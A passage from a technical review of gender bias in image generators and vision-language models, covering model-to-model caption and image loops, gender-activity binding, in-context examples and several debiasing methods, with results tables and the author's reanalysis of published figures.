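To find out why, Hirota and colleagues repainted one random body part, such as a hand, in each test photograph. The test set had 2.3 men for every woman both before and after the repainting. The table gives the number of men per woman in the models' predictions. ResNet-50 and Swin-T are classifiers that list what a picture contains.

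| Model | Mixed set, untouched photos | Mixed set, repainted part | Fully repainted set, untouched photos | Fully repainted set, repainted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Swin-T | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| ClipCap | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

After training on the mixed set, ClipCap's captions went from 2.5 men per woman to fewer men than women when a hand or head in the image was repainted. After training on the original photographs, the same repainting changed the ratio only from 2.3 to 2.5, so it hadn't made the people look more female.

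The direction results from the gender ratios in the mixed set. COCO shows more men than women, so most of the gender-swapped copies show women. If the training photographs have the same ratio as the test set, about 70% of the real people are men and about 70% of the painted ones are women. Traces of painting therefore become evidence for "woman". In the fully repainted set, the traces appear equally often on women and men, so they don't indicate gender.

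This also suggests why Chen and colleagues saw no such effect when 20% or 80% of the images were generated. They chose the replacements at random, so a generated image was about as likely to show a woman as a real one was. Balancing does harm because it links gender to whether an image is real or generated.

### Using balanced images without the shortcut

Qraitem and colleagues avoid the shortcut by training the model first on balanced generated images and then on real ones, so it never trains on both at once. Training on the real images can bring back their bias. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore retrain only the model's last layer on real images.

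They tested this on recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond women far outnumber blond men. After ordinary training, accuracy was 94.9% on average across the groups but only 47.8% for the worst group. Using balanced images from Stable Diffusion in the first stage raised the worst group's accuracy to 76.4%, and using generators they had tuned on the real photographs raised it to 84.1%. Average accuracy fell to between 84% and 88% because some other groups did worse. An older method, which uses no generated images and gives more weight to the worst group during training, did slightly better, with 88.9% accuracy for that group.

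Generated images helped when the real data was extremely skewed. When 99.9% of the training photographs followed the stereotype, the older method scored 27.2% on the worst group, compared with 81.8% for the best generated set.

The approach can also lower performance on the worst group. When the task was to recognise gender in faces of adults and children, the model scored 74.3% on that group with ordinary training and 62.0% when the first stage was added with plain Stable Diffusion images. With images from one of the tuned generators, the score fell further, to 57.9%. That generator's pictures of girls covered a narrow range of ages and looks, the same lack of variety that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found in newer models.

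Research on face recognition is just as divided. In the tests reported in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), a model trained on real faces generally had smaller accuracy gaps between women and men than models trained on synthetic faces. *SynthFaces* (2026), a collection built to be demographically balanced, improved parity between groups in face recognition and in answering questions about people's demographics. The generators used to make it still have biases, and their images of groups that were rare in their training data may be less varied or less realistic, so having equal numbers of women and men in a training set doesn't guarantee that its images of both are equally useful for training.

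## What happens when other models read generated images

Generated images can affect another model's output without being used to train it. The second model may describe the images, decide who in them is doing what, or receive them as examples in its prompt. In tests of these three uses, the effects on gender ranged from a few tenths of a percentage point to more than 40 points. Much of that variation seems to depend on whether the text accompanying an image mentions gender.

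### A photograph, a description and a new image

Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, linked two models in a loop. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described photographs, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew the descriptions. Each photograph went through these steps:

1. LLaVA receives the photograph and an instruction to describe the person's activity or emotion in at most 50 to 60 words, ignoring other aspects of the picture.
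2. Stable Diffusion generates a new image from the description alone.
3. LLaVA picks the gender, age group and ethnicity of the person in the new image from a fixed list.
4. The researchers compare these answers with the labels that came with the photograph.

This test reverses the prompt-caption test, starting and ending with an image instead of a text. The photographs came from two collections, PHASE and RAF-DB. PHASE contains everyday scenes from the web, with human labels for perceived gender, activity and emotion. RAF-DB contains close-ups of faces sorted by emotion.

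The largest change for any activity was in dance and music, where women made up 22.80% of the people in the photographs and 66.24% of those in the new images.

Most of LLaVA's descriptions called the subject "a person" or "they", even when the photograph clearly showed a man or a woman. Stable Diffusion therefore received a prompt that left the gender unspecified, so the loop largely tests context-to-gender bias, with a long neutral prompt in place of a short one. That bias doesn't always run in the same direction, since the models in Girrbach and colleagues' study drew mostly men with musical instruments.

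The overall shares hide changes in both directions, but the study's published statistics are enough to estimate them. Let b be the number of photographs of men that became images of women, and c the number that changed the other way. With two genders, the study's test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For dance and music, the rise from 22.80% to 66.24% of 3,085 pictures makes b − c about 1,340. The reported χ² is 1,155, so b + c must be about 1,555, which gives b ≈ 1,447 and c ≈ 107. The same calculation works for other groups in PHASE:

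| Photographs | Women before | Women after | Men who became women | Women who became men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and music | 22.8% | 66.2% | 61% | 15% |
| Sports | 9.3% | 19.9% | 16% | 44% |
| Happiness | 50.4% | 77.2% | 68% | 14% |

Dogan and colleagues note that the rise in women's share for sports goes against the stereotype of sport as male. The last two columns suggest a different reading, because a sportswoman became a man about 44% of the time, while a sportsman became a woman only 16% of the time. Women's share still rose because the photographs showed almost ten men for every woman, so there were far more men to change. If someone used this loop to make substitutes for photographs of female athletes, almost half of the substitutes would show men.

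For dance and music, descriptions of photographs of men produced images of women 61% of the time, compared with 85% for photographs of women. The rates would have been equal if the descriptions had carried no gender information, so they carried some. It may have come from the occasional gender word, or from details of the activity that Stable Diffusion associates with one gender.

The paper's text gives the same happiness percentages for both collections, 59.14% before and 91.96% after. The counts in its results table work out to 50.4% before and 77.2% after for PHASE, and 61.2% before and 94.5% after for RAF-DB, so the repeated figures probably belong to RAF-DB.

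Dogan and colleagues connect the increase in women to the stereotype that women are more emotional. But judging by the published overlap scores for PHASE, women's share rose by about 32 points among people with neutral expressions and 27 points among those with happy ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 seems to favour women when a prompt describes almost any facial expression, including a neutral one.

### Whether the new images are harder to recognise

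In a separate test, LLaVA chose an activity or emotion from a list for each photograph and then for each new image. An answer counted as correct if it matched the photograph's original label. This test comes closer to measuring functional harm than counting men and women does.

| Photographs | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after | Women minus men, before | Women minus men, after |
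|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (PHASE) | 70.7% | 66.7% | 84.1% | 75.7% | −3.98 | −8.38 |
| Happiness (PHASE) | 76.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 81.2% | +10.96 | +4.88 |
| Happiness (RAF-DB) | 82.7% | 84.7% | 46.8% | 53.4% | +1.94 | +6.53 |
| Caring (PHASE) | 43.8% | 32.3% | 48.1% | 70.3% | −11.49 | +22.12 |

For sports, recognition improved for both genders, but women's shortfall grew from 3.98 to 8.38 percentage points. Dogan and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy can rise while fairness gets worse. Their regression doesn't directly test whether the gap grew, because it estimates one average gender difference for the photographs and new images together. A rough check on the counts is inconclusive. A change this large would occur about 17% of the time if the true gap in percentage points had stayed the same, and about 3% of the time if the true gap in odds had stayed the same.

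By the estimates above, nearly three quarters of the women in the generated sports images correspond to men in the original photographs. The shortfall may have grown because Stable Diffusion draws sportswomen less recognisably, or because the photographs of men that became images of women showed activities that were already harder to identify.

For happiness, women had the higher success rate throughout. Their lead narrowed in PHASE by too much to be chance, but this isn't much of an improvement, because women's success rate fell by more than six points while men's hardly changed. Women's lead widened in RAF-DB, but this could easily be chance, because only 252 of the new faces were labelled male.

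The overall drop in the success rate on RAF-DB, from about 84% to 53%, is more striking. LLaVA's description may have left out the smile, Stable Diffusion may have failed to draw it, or LLaVA may have failed to detect it in the new image. The success rate alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

The figures for caring go from a shortfall for women to a large lead, but each group contains only 27 to 37 images, too few to support a conclusion in either direction.

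### What one pass can show

The main experiment ran each photograph through the loop once. Dogan and colleagues justified this with a small test of repeated passes, in which successive descriptions and images soon became very similar. That doesn't show that the gender shares had stabilized, because pictures of a man dancing and a woman dancing can also have similar vectors.

The switching rates give a rough idea of what more passes might do. Let w be the share of women before a pass, p the share of men who become women, and q the share of women who become men. After the pass, the share is

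w′ = w(1 − q) + (1 − w)p

If p and q stayed the same in every pass, w would approach p / (p + q) whatever its starting value, which is about 80% for dance and music and 27% for sports. These figures are only illustrations, because the rates might well change once the captions describe generated images instead of photographs. With constant rates, repeating the loop moves the images towards the generator's default for each activity. This needn't push every activity towards the same gender or exaggerate the original imbalance.

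Another weakness is that humans labelled gender in the photographs but LLaVA labelled it in the generated images, so some of the measured change could come from the switch in labeller. Labelling errors could not plausibly explain a rise of 43 points in dance and music, but smaller results are less certain. If LLaVA mislabelled 12% of generated women as men, the error rate Lyu and colleagues measured for the detector FairFace, the true share of sportswomen who became men would be about 36%, not the measured 44%.

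Dogan and colleagues also looked for a cause by mapping which parts of each picture influenced LLaVA's choice of activity or emotion. They suspect that hair acts as a shortcut, since it often differs between men and women. For sports, hair accounted for 23% of the influence after adjusting for the size of each region, slightly less than the 25% it would have if the influence were spread evenly across the four regions (hair, face, body and background). The maps also concern the wrong step, because most of the change in gender must happen when Stable Diffusion draws a picture from a description that doesn't mention gender.

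### Who is repairing the car?

In the loop, an error could come from the describer, the generator or the labeller. In *GABInsight*, Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues (2024) used DALL-E 3 to make about 5,500 images of activities associated with one gender, such as repairing things. To remove the generator's errors before other models read the images, human reviewers discarded those that showed the wrong activity or the wrong people. The remaining errors came mainly from the models reading the images.

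Each activity appeared in four kinds of scene. The person performing it was of either the expected or the unexpected gender, and was either alone or with someone of the other gender who was not taking part. The researchers call the test Gender-Activity Binding because a model has to connect the activity to the right person.

The test covered 12 vision-language models, including four versions of CLIP. Each model received an image and two captions, such as "a woman is repairing and a man is in the scene" and the same sentence with the genders swapped. The model's answer was the caption whose vector was closer to the image's vector. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

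When the picture showed one person and the captions mentioned only that person, accuracy was about 80% whether the person's gender was expected or unexpected for the activity. A model can succeed at this just by recognising a man or a woman. With two people in the picture, accuracy averaged a little over 60% when the expected gender performed the activity and a little under 50% when the unexpected gender did, a drop of 13.2 points. So when a woman repaired something while a man stood by, the models tended to pick the caption that said the man did the repair.

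Abdollahi and colleagues also report that accuracy dropped 33.2 points when the expected gender joined a scene in which the unexpected gender was performing the action. Accuracy for the expected gender was also about 20 points lower with two people than with one, which suggests that much of the drop comes from the harder scene. The 13.2-point difference is the better estimate of gender bias because it compares only scenes with two people.

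The models could also barely tell who was acting, averaging only about 55% accuracy across both kinds of two-person scene. A model that recognised the actor in 10% of images, and otherwise guessed with a 57% preference for the stereotyped caption, would score about 61% on scenes that match the stereotype and 49% on scenes that contradict it, close to the actual results. A mild preference can therefore decide many answers when a model can rarely recognise the actor.

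The researchers then reversed the task. A model received one caption and chose between two images, one with the expected gender acting and one with the unexpected gender. Accuracy was now close to 50% for both kinds of caption. To see why the bias might disappear, treat the score as having two parts:

score(image, caption) = match(image, caption) + advantage(caption)

A model's score for an image and a caption combines how well the two match with a part that depends only on the caption. The caption part is higher for stereotyped captions, so it affects the result when a model compares two captions for one image. When the model compares two images for one caption, this part is the same for both and cancels out. The result then depends only on the match, which evidently contains little information about who is performing the action.

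Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that the bias lies mainly in the text encoder. They compared text vectors alone and found that "a person is doing" a stereotyped activity was closer to the version with the expected gender for 59% to 100% of the activities, depending on the model. The 59% isn't clearly different from half, since the whole dataset has at most about 50 activities across three lists.

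A tagger that picks the best text for an image may choose one that describes the man as doing the repair. A search engine that picks images for a text wouldn't have this bias towards the man, but it would return the wrong scene about half the time.

This kind of error is easy to miss because a caption that swaps the actor and the bystander still mentions one man and one woman, so it passes a check of gender words. Many captioning tests also use only pictures of one person, where the error can't occur.

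DALL-E 3 may draw the actor less clearly when a woman does something it associates with men, which would lower accuracy on this test even if the model reading the image had no bias. Overall image quality was similar for expected and unexpected actors, but the images could still differ in how clearly they show who holds the spanner. The tested models also belong to an older type that matches images with given texts. A current captioner writes its own sentence and might avoid saying who is doing the work, for example by writing "two people working on a car".

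### Generated pictures as examples in a prompt

Many vision-language models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. For captioning, the prompt might contain four captioned pictures followed by a new picture to describe. Xiang and colleagues built a test called VL-BICLE to measure how such examples affect gender errors. They first used real photographs as examples, then replaced them with generated images.

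With real photographs, examples of one gender raised the error rate mostly for the other. Without examples, Phi-3.5-vision made few gender errors, at almost the same rate for men and women. After eight examples of men, its error rate was 1.88 points higher for women, and after eight examples of women, it was 2.14 points higher for men. Selecting examples by their similarity to the new picture didn't help, because the pool contained twice as many men as women.

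The effect was much larger when the model had to choose between "his" and "her" in pictures of two people. Qwen-VL picked the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight male examples, compared with 9.7% after eight female ones. But in a third task, where models answered questions such as "Is this person sitting or standing?", the gender of the examples made no consistent difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples affect gender bias only when the answer involves gendered words.

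Caption scores barely reflected these changes. For any given model, image collection and number of examples, changing how the examples were chosen shifted average CLIPScore by at most 0.67, while the averages were between 25 and 35. For Phi-3.5-vision, switching from eight male examples to eight female ones moved the gender gap by about four points but CLIPScore by only 0.27. A developer who monitored CLIPScore would probably not notice that the captioner had started to misgender men instead of women.

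To test generated images, Xiang and colleagues prompted FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with captions from the example pool that stated the person's gender. They then replaced the photographs with the generated images and left the captions unchanged. The pictures that the models had to describe were still real photographs.

Most models' captions mentioned gender less often when generated images replaced the photographs. With eight male examples, the share of MiniCPM's captions that did so fell from 89.5% to 81.9% with FLUX images. Captions without a gender word count as correct, so this drop alone could make a model appear to improve.

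To control for this, the researchers calculated the error rate only among captions that mentioned gender:

error rate = (captions with the wrong gender) / (captions that mention gender)

Suppose a model captions 1,000 pictures of women, mentions gender in 900 of them and gets 18 wrong. Its error rate is 1.8% of all captions and 2.0% of those that mention gender. If it then mentions gender in only 800 and gets 16 wrong, the first rate falls to 1.6% but the second stays at 2.0%. Only the second rate shows that the model is no better at recognising women.

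The table gives the results with four examples. The gap is the absolute difference between the error rates for men and women, in percentage points, so a negative change means the two rates are closer.

| Model | Gender in examples | Gap with photographs | Change with FLUX | Change with Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 | Men | 2.82 | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | Men | 2.24 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
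| MiniCPM | Men | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL | Men | 0.44 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Idefics3 | Women | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | Women | 0.91 | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| MiniCPM | Women | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-VL | Women | 0.35 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

Errors became more equal for three of the four models. The exception, MiniCPM, had no measurable gap with photographs, so it could not improve. With eight examples, MiniCPM did improve, but Idefics3 got worse or stayed the same with female examples, and Qwen3-VL did not improve with male ones.

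All these changes are small. With 1,065 test photographs of each gender, 0.2 points is about two captions. Phi-3.5-vision had the largest improvement, 0.90 points with eight female examples from FLUX, but its gap typically varied by about 0.8 points between runs with different examples. The consistency across two generators is better evidence of an effect than any single change.

The control for gender words isn't complete, either. A model may switch to "person" mainly for pictures where gender is hard to see. The remaining pictures would then be easier, and the error rate would fall even if the model hadn't improved at reading them. Comparing only the photographs for which a model mentions gender both before and after the swap would avoid this problem.

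Xiang and colleagues suggest generated examples as a simple way to reduce bias, partly because a prompt gives more control over what the picture contains, but they didn't test which part of the pictures made the difference. The experiment shows that generated examples don't necessarily make a captioner more biased, and that CLIPScore changed by no more than about 0.5 points after the swap.

### When the bias passes on

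In all three experiments, the bias depended on what a model had to fill in. The experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them can suggest an explanation but not prove it.

Dogan and colleagues' descriptions didn't mention gender, so Stable Diffusion used its default gender. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the captions given to the generator stated gender, so its defaults about who appears had little chance to matter. Abdollahi and colleagues' captions also stated both genders, but the models' vectors contained little information about which person was acting, and the answer followed a stereotype.

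If LLaVA had correctly stated the gender of everyone in the dance and music photographs, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 had followed it 98% of the time, the share of women would have gone from 22.8% to about 24%, instead of 66%. The 98% figure is what Seshadri and colleagues found for an older version of Stable Diffusion with its own training captions. Running the same photographs through the loop twice, with and without an instruction to mention gender, would test how much the missing word matters.

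LLaVA omitted gender partly because it was instructed to ignore everything except the activity or emotion. By contrast, one captioner in Luccioni and colleagues' study nearly always used a gendered word. A loop built with that captioner would probably preserve the mix of men and women much better, but it would also pass on the captioner's mistakes and label people from appearance alone.

Stating gender wouldn't solve the problem of binding each role to the right person. "A man repairs a car while a woman watches" is clear, but if it reverses the roles, the next model will reproduce the error in its image or text.

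There is much less evidence about objects. None of the three studies compared which objects appeared with men and with women in the second model's output. Even if a description called the wearer of an apron "a person", the apron might lead the generator to draw a woman. To help test this, researchers could remove the objects from Dogan and colleagues' descriptions, generate the images again and see whether the shares of men and women change.

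## Whether balancing men and women also corrects objects and alignment

Most methods for correcting gender bias in image models aim for equal numbers of men and women from neutral prompts. Equal numbers don't remove differences in objects by themselves. Let w be the share of images that show women, and f(women) and f(men) the shares of each gender's images that contain an apron. Then

share of all images with an apron = w × f(women) + (1 − w) × f(men)

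Balancing changes only w, the share of images that show women. If aprons appear in 30% of images of women and 10% of images of men, reducing w from 80% to 50% lowers the overall share of images with aprons from 26% to 20%, but the object frequency disparity between women and men stays at 20 percentage points. To reduce that disparity, a method must also change how often the model generates aprons with each gender.

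No study appears to have counted the objects beside men and women before and after balancing. Several have done something similar, and their results depend heavily on the method.

### Three places to intervene

The simplest correction is to change the prompt. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure et al., 2025) introduces InterMit, a method that can replace "a photo of a doctor" with equal numbers of prompts for male and female doctors. This balances men and women as long as the model follows the gender words, but the images will have all the object differences that gendered prompts produce.

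Other methods change the text vectors before the denoising network receives them. *BioPro* compares prompts such as "a male person who works as a doctor" and the female version, finds the main directions in which their vectors differ, and removes those directions from the prompt's vector **e**:

**e**′ = **e** − UUᵀ**e**

The columns of U are the gender directions. In a test of ten stereotyped occupations with FLUX.1-dev, this step alone only reduced the more common gender's share of an occupation's images from 93.2% to 92.1%. The network still has to generate a person, and apparently defaults to the more common gender. *BioPro* therefore adds a push towards the less common gender, which lowered the share to 67.8%.

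Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, intervene during denoising. Their method picks "female" or "male" at random for each image and adds the chosen gender to cross-attention as if it were an extra word:

output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, a]) × [V, V(gender)]

V holds the information from each word. A small added network computes the scores a, which set how strongly the gender affects each position in the image. Park and colleagues trained this network with outlines of the people in its training images so that it would change the person but not the rest of the image.

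### What happens to the surroundings

Older corrections often changed more than the person. When they varied the race of "a successful man with his house", the house changed too, and some groups got run-down ones. To measure such side effects for gender, Park and colleagues generated images of 36 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same starting noise before and after each correction. They then compared each pair with DINO, an image-recognition network. These are the results for prompts that named a background, with their imbalance score converted into the share of the more common gender:

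| Method | More common gender | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.5% | – |
| UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights | 74.5% | 0.747 |
| Interpret Diffusion, which adds a fixed gender direction | 65.5% | 0.618 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 53% | 0.941 |

With 160 images per occupation, tossing a coin for each image would also give about 53%, so the balance is as good as it could be. The method should reverse the model's own choice of gender in about half the images. Even if the other half didn't change, the reversed ones must have an average similarity of at least 0.88.

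Since the method assigns gender at random and barely alters the background, background objects should appear about equally often with men and with women. This is less certain for clothes because they lie inside the person's outline. The correction also keeps the default surroundings, so a female mechanic gets the workshop that the model would have drawn for a man. Park and colleagues tested occupation prompts without a gender word, so their results don't show whether "a woman cooking" and "a man cooking" would still produce different kitchens.

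Shukla and colleagues looked for side effects across eight characteristics, including gender, clothing and environment. They balanced one at a time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using an existing method called ITI-GEN, and found that other characteristics became less balanced in over 29% of cases. They also propose a score that predicts these effects:

IS = d(before) − d(after)

Here d measures how far the actual mix of, say, clothes is from an even mix, from 0 (even) to 1 (all the same). The predictions correlated at 0.65 with the results of real corrections.

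Images can still be stereotyped when the score is positive. Suppose a model draws only men in suits for "a lawyer", and always draws women in dresses when the prompt asks for a woman. Balancing gender changes the clothes from all suits to half suits and half dresses. With those two kinds of clothing, IS is 1, the best possible score, although the clothes in every image match the gender stereotype.

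Choi and colleagues tested a correction on images of objects without people. They added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas aimed at men, women and four other groups, and differences between paired groups fell by 30.9% on average. This drop probably wasn't just because they chose the most stereotyped cases, which might look milder on a second try, since changing "for" to "targeted at" reduced the differences by only 0.4%.

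| Model | Difference between groups | Uniformity within groups |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

Only FLUX.2 Pro improved on both measures. GPT Image-1's cars for men and for women had formed separate clusters, and the added words merged them into one tight cluster. If every car is the same silver saloon, the disparity between men and women is zero, but users have swapped one fixed design for another. The evidence for this new default is weaker than that for smaller group differences, because the changes in uniformity were not statistically significant overall. The percentages also combine gender with age and ethnicity.

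### The pink hat

A correction that works on a plain prompt can fail when the prompt mentions clothes. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) added phrases such as "wearing a pink hat" and "carrying a briefcase" to occupation prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In CLIP's text vectors, "pink" is strongly associated with women. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) also lists "pink", "child" and reading among the terms that an image model associates with femininity.

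Li and colleagues propose a bias adherence score to measure how much such context words contribute. For each word i and gender k, they add two similarities:

s(i, k) = cos(main word, word i) + cos(gender k, word i)

B(k) = Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) over context words / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) over all words

score = the larger of |0.5 − B(woman)| and |0.5 − B(man)|

The main word might be "assistant" and the context words "pink" and "hat". The constant τ controls how much the highest similarities dominate. A score of 0 means the main word and its context have equal influence.

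The score therefore doesn't measure which gender a prompt favours. If a prompt had three context words, each with as much weight as the main word, B would be 0.75 and the score 0.25, even if every word were equally close to "woman" and "man". The score seems more useful for setting the strength of a correction. When Li and colleagues removed it from their method, imbalance rose from 0.04 to 0.16.

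That method, called CBC, removes the gender component from context words. If the image leans toward one gender during denoising, CBC adds back some of the other gender's component. The researchers compared it with three existing corrections. Imbalance is 0 when there are equal numbers of men and women, and VQAScore is a vision-language model's rating of how well an image matches its prompt.

| Method | Imbalance, plain prompt | VQAScore, plain prompt | Imbalance, phrase added | VQAScore, phrase added |
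|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| DGDebias | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| CBC | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Some results reversed sharply in ways that don't show up in the averages. DGDebias balanced men and women almost perfectly for chief executives with the plain prompt (an imbalance of 0.04), but the imbalance rose to 0.61 with the added phrases. FairQueue kept the numbers balanced but portrayed the occupation less accurately, producing doctors who looked like assistants. Li and colleagues attribute its low VQAScore to a conflict between forced balance and the associations of the added words. But FairQueue scored even lower on plain prompts, so the added words can't be the main cause.

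Some objects also tended to appear together. In the failed images for "carrying a briefcase", the person wore a suit whether or not the gender correction had worked. Pink hats often appeared with green fields, perhaps because few training pictures show pink hats in offices. Li and colleagues also say that images of men in pink hats were worse than those of women, but their VQAScores pool the two, so the size of the gap is unknown.

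Another test removed the "woman" component from individual words in the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat". Removing it from only "assistant", "pink" or "hat" hardly affected the person's gender, probably because neighbouring words carry some of the same information. Removing it from a whole phrase, either "an assistant" or "a pink hat", produced a man. Removing it from both phrases produced a hat with nobody wearing it, because the vector for "woman" also carries the meaning "human".

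Moving the person to a different setting doesn't reliably break these associations either. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) placed 92 occupations in related and unrelated scenes, and the images mostly kept each occupation's typical clothes, tools and gender. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image drew every dancer as a woman in every kind of scene.

### One correction, several tasks

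Zhao and colleagues and *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* each test a single correction on image generation, classification and search. Zhao and colleagues train a series of simple classifiers to predict gender from a model's vectors, remove the directions that the classifiers use, and put the same neutral value in their place for every input. The closed-form method keeps part of the gender component:

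**u** = α**g** + √(1 − α²)**r**

Here **g** is the direction of the gender component and **r** is the direction of everything else, both with length 1. Setting α to 0 removes gender completely. The method calculates a compromise value of α for each prompt.

The table shows results before and after correction, with *BioPro* for comparison. CLIPScores are raw cosines multiplied by 100.

| Method and image model | More common gender, neutral prompts | Wrong gender, gendered prompts | Gap between male and female prompts | CLIPScore |
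|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL | 83.3% → 78.7% | 2.35% → 0.78% | 3.87 → 1.48 points | not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues, CoDi | 84.9% → 81.2% | 5.54% → 2.53% | 3.94 → 3.62 points | not reported |
| Closed-form method, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 84% → 78% | 24.6% → 25.4% | not reported | 32.8 → 24.2 |
| *BioPro*, FLUX.1-dev | 93.2% → 67.8% | 0% → 0.2% | not reported | 29.1 → 28.8 |

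The closed-form method's shares of the more common gender are converted from its imbalance score. Its error rates are high because annotators checked only the five prompts with the lowest CLIPScores.

Balance and alignment didn't improve together. Zhao and colleagues' correction cut gender errors in Stable Diffusion XL by two thirds but only slightly improved the balance. The gap between male and female prompts also shrank, to 1.48 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of about one point at the new error rate, so little of the remaining gap may be real. In CoDi, errors halved while the gap hardly changed. The closed-form method improved the balance about as much, but its CLIPScore fell by a quarter. Since gender errors barely changed on the prompts that annotators checked, the images probably lost something else, such as recognisable signs of the occupation, though an average score can't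 show what.

A bad correction can make a model ignore gender words altogether. With DeAR, an older method, Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong gender in 44.6% of images from gendered prompts. The error rates for men and women differed by 89.3 points, so prompts for one gender failed about 89% of the time and prompts for the other almost never did.

The two corrections also had uneven effects on the other tasks, which used real photographs. Both reduced gender skew in search results much more than gender differences in classification, so balancing search results doesn't ensure a similar improvement in classification. The closed-form method reduced skew in search results on Flickr30k from 20.3 to 11.8, with little loss of search accuracy. But when CLIP had to recognise people's occupations, the average gap in correct answers between women and men fell only from 8.9 to 8.3 points. Zhao and colleagues'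 correction cut search skew by 59% for one version of CLIP, but reduced differences in how often it assigned each occupation to women and to men by only 14%.

### Leaving requested gender alone

*BioPro* argues that a correction should apply only where gender is unspecified. A prompt for "a doctor" should produce men and women equally often, but a prompt for "a female doctor" should still produce a woman. Captions should likewise use "person" when the picture leaves the gender unclear and keep "woman" when it is clear.

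The image results in the table come close to this goal, with wrong-gender images rising only from 0% to 0.2%, but the caption results do not. *BioPro* reduced gendered words in LLaVA-1.5's captions of ambiguous photographs from 36.2% to 23.0%, but also reduced them in captions of clear photographs from 80.3% to 68.7%. With LLaVA-NeXT, the unwanted reduction for clear photographs was 8.5 points, larger than the intended reduction of 3.6 points for ambiguous ones. As a result, blind readers would lose correct information in many captions of clear photographs.

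This principle doesn't settle what should happen to objects, because an added handbag doesn't contradict any gender word.

### What averages can hide

Many papers on these corrections report how evenly the genders appear and an average score for the whole set of images. The closed-form method and *BioPro* also test gendered prompts, but average the CLIPScores over men and women. *FairImagen* (2025) combines fairness, accuracy and image quality into one average, and *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports gender and race diversity alongside a score for whether the requested concept is preserved.

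Suppose images of women and men both score 0.75 for prompt-caption alignment before a correction, and 0.80 and 0.68 after it. The overall average falls by only 0.01, but a gap of 0.12 opens between the two groups. Neither the average nor a count of men and women is enough to detect the gap or identify which objects changed.

CLIPScore also gives higher scores to stereotyped pictures. Based on the photographs of doctors and nurses that Kuchlous and colleagues scored, a shift in gender balance as large as *BioPro*'s would lower the average by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the table's scale, even if the pictures were equally good. If *BioPro*'s average includes neutral prompts, this bias could therefore explain its entire 0.3-point drop.

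*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) reports the difference in image quality between genders separately from the imbalance in numbers. Its method repeatedly estimates the finished image during denoising, uses CLIP to check the gender of the person shown, and adjusts the text vectors. Across six occupations in Stable Diffusion 2.1, it lowered the imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 and the quality gap from 1.84 to 1.40. An older method, EntiGen, halved the imbalance to 0.42 but raised the quality gap to 2.10.

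The improvement in quality is uncertain because the uncorrected model's quality gap varied by about 0.63 between runs. In a second comparison by Kim and colleagues, the uncorrected model had a gap of only 1.06, and the same method raised it to 1.44 while cutting the imbalance from 0.82 to 0.25. Adjusting the text vectors only at the start of denoising left the imbalance at 0.81 and raised the quality gap to 5.76.
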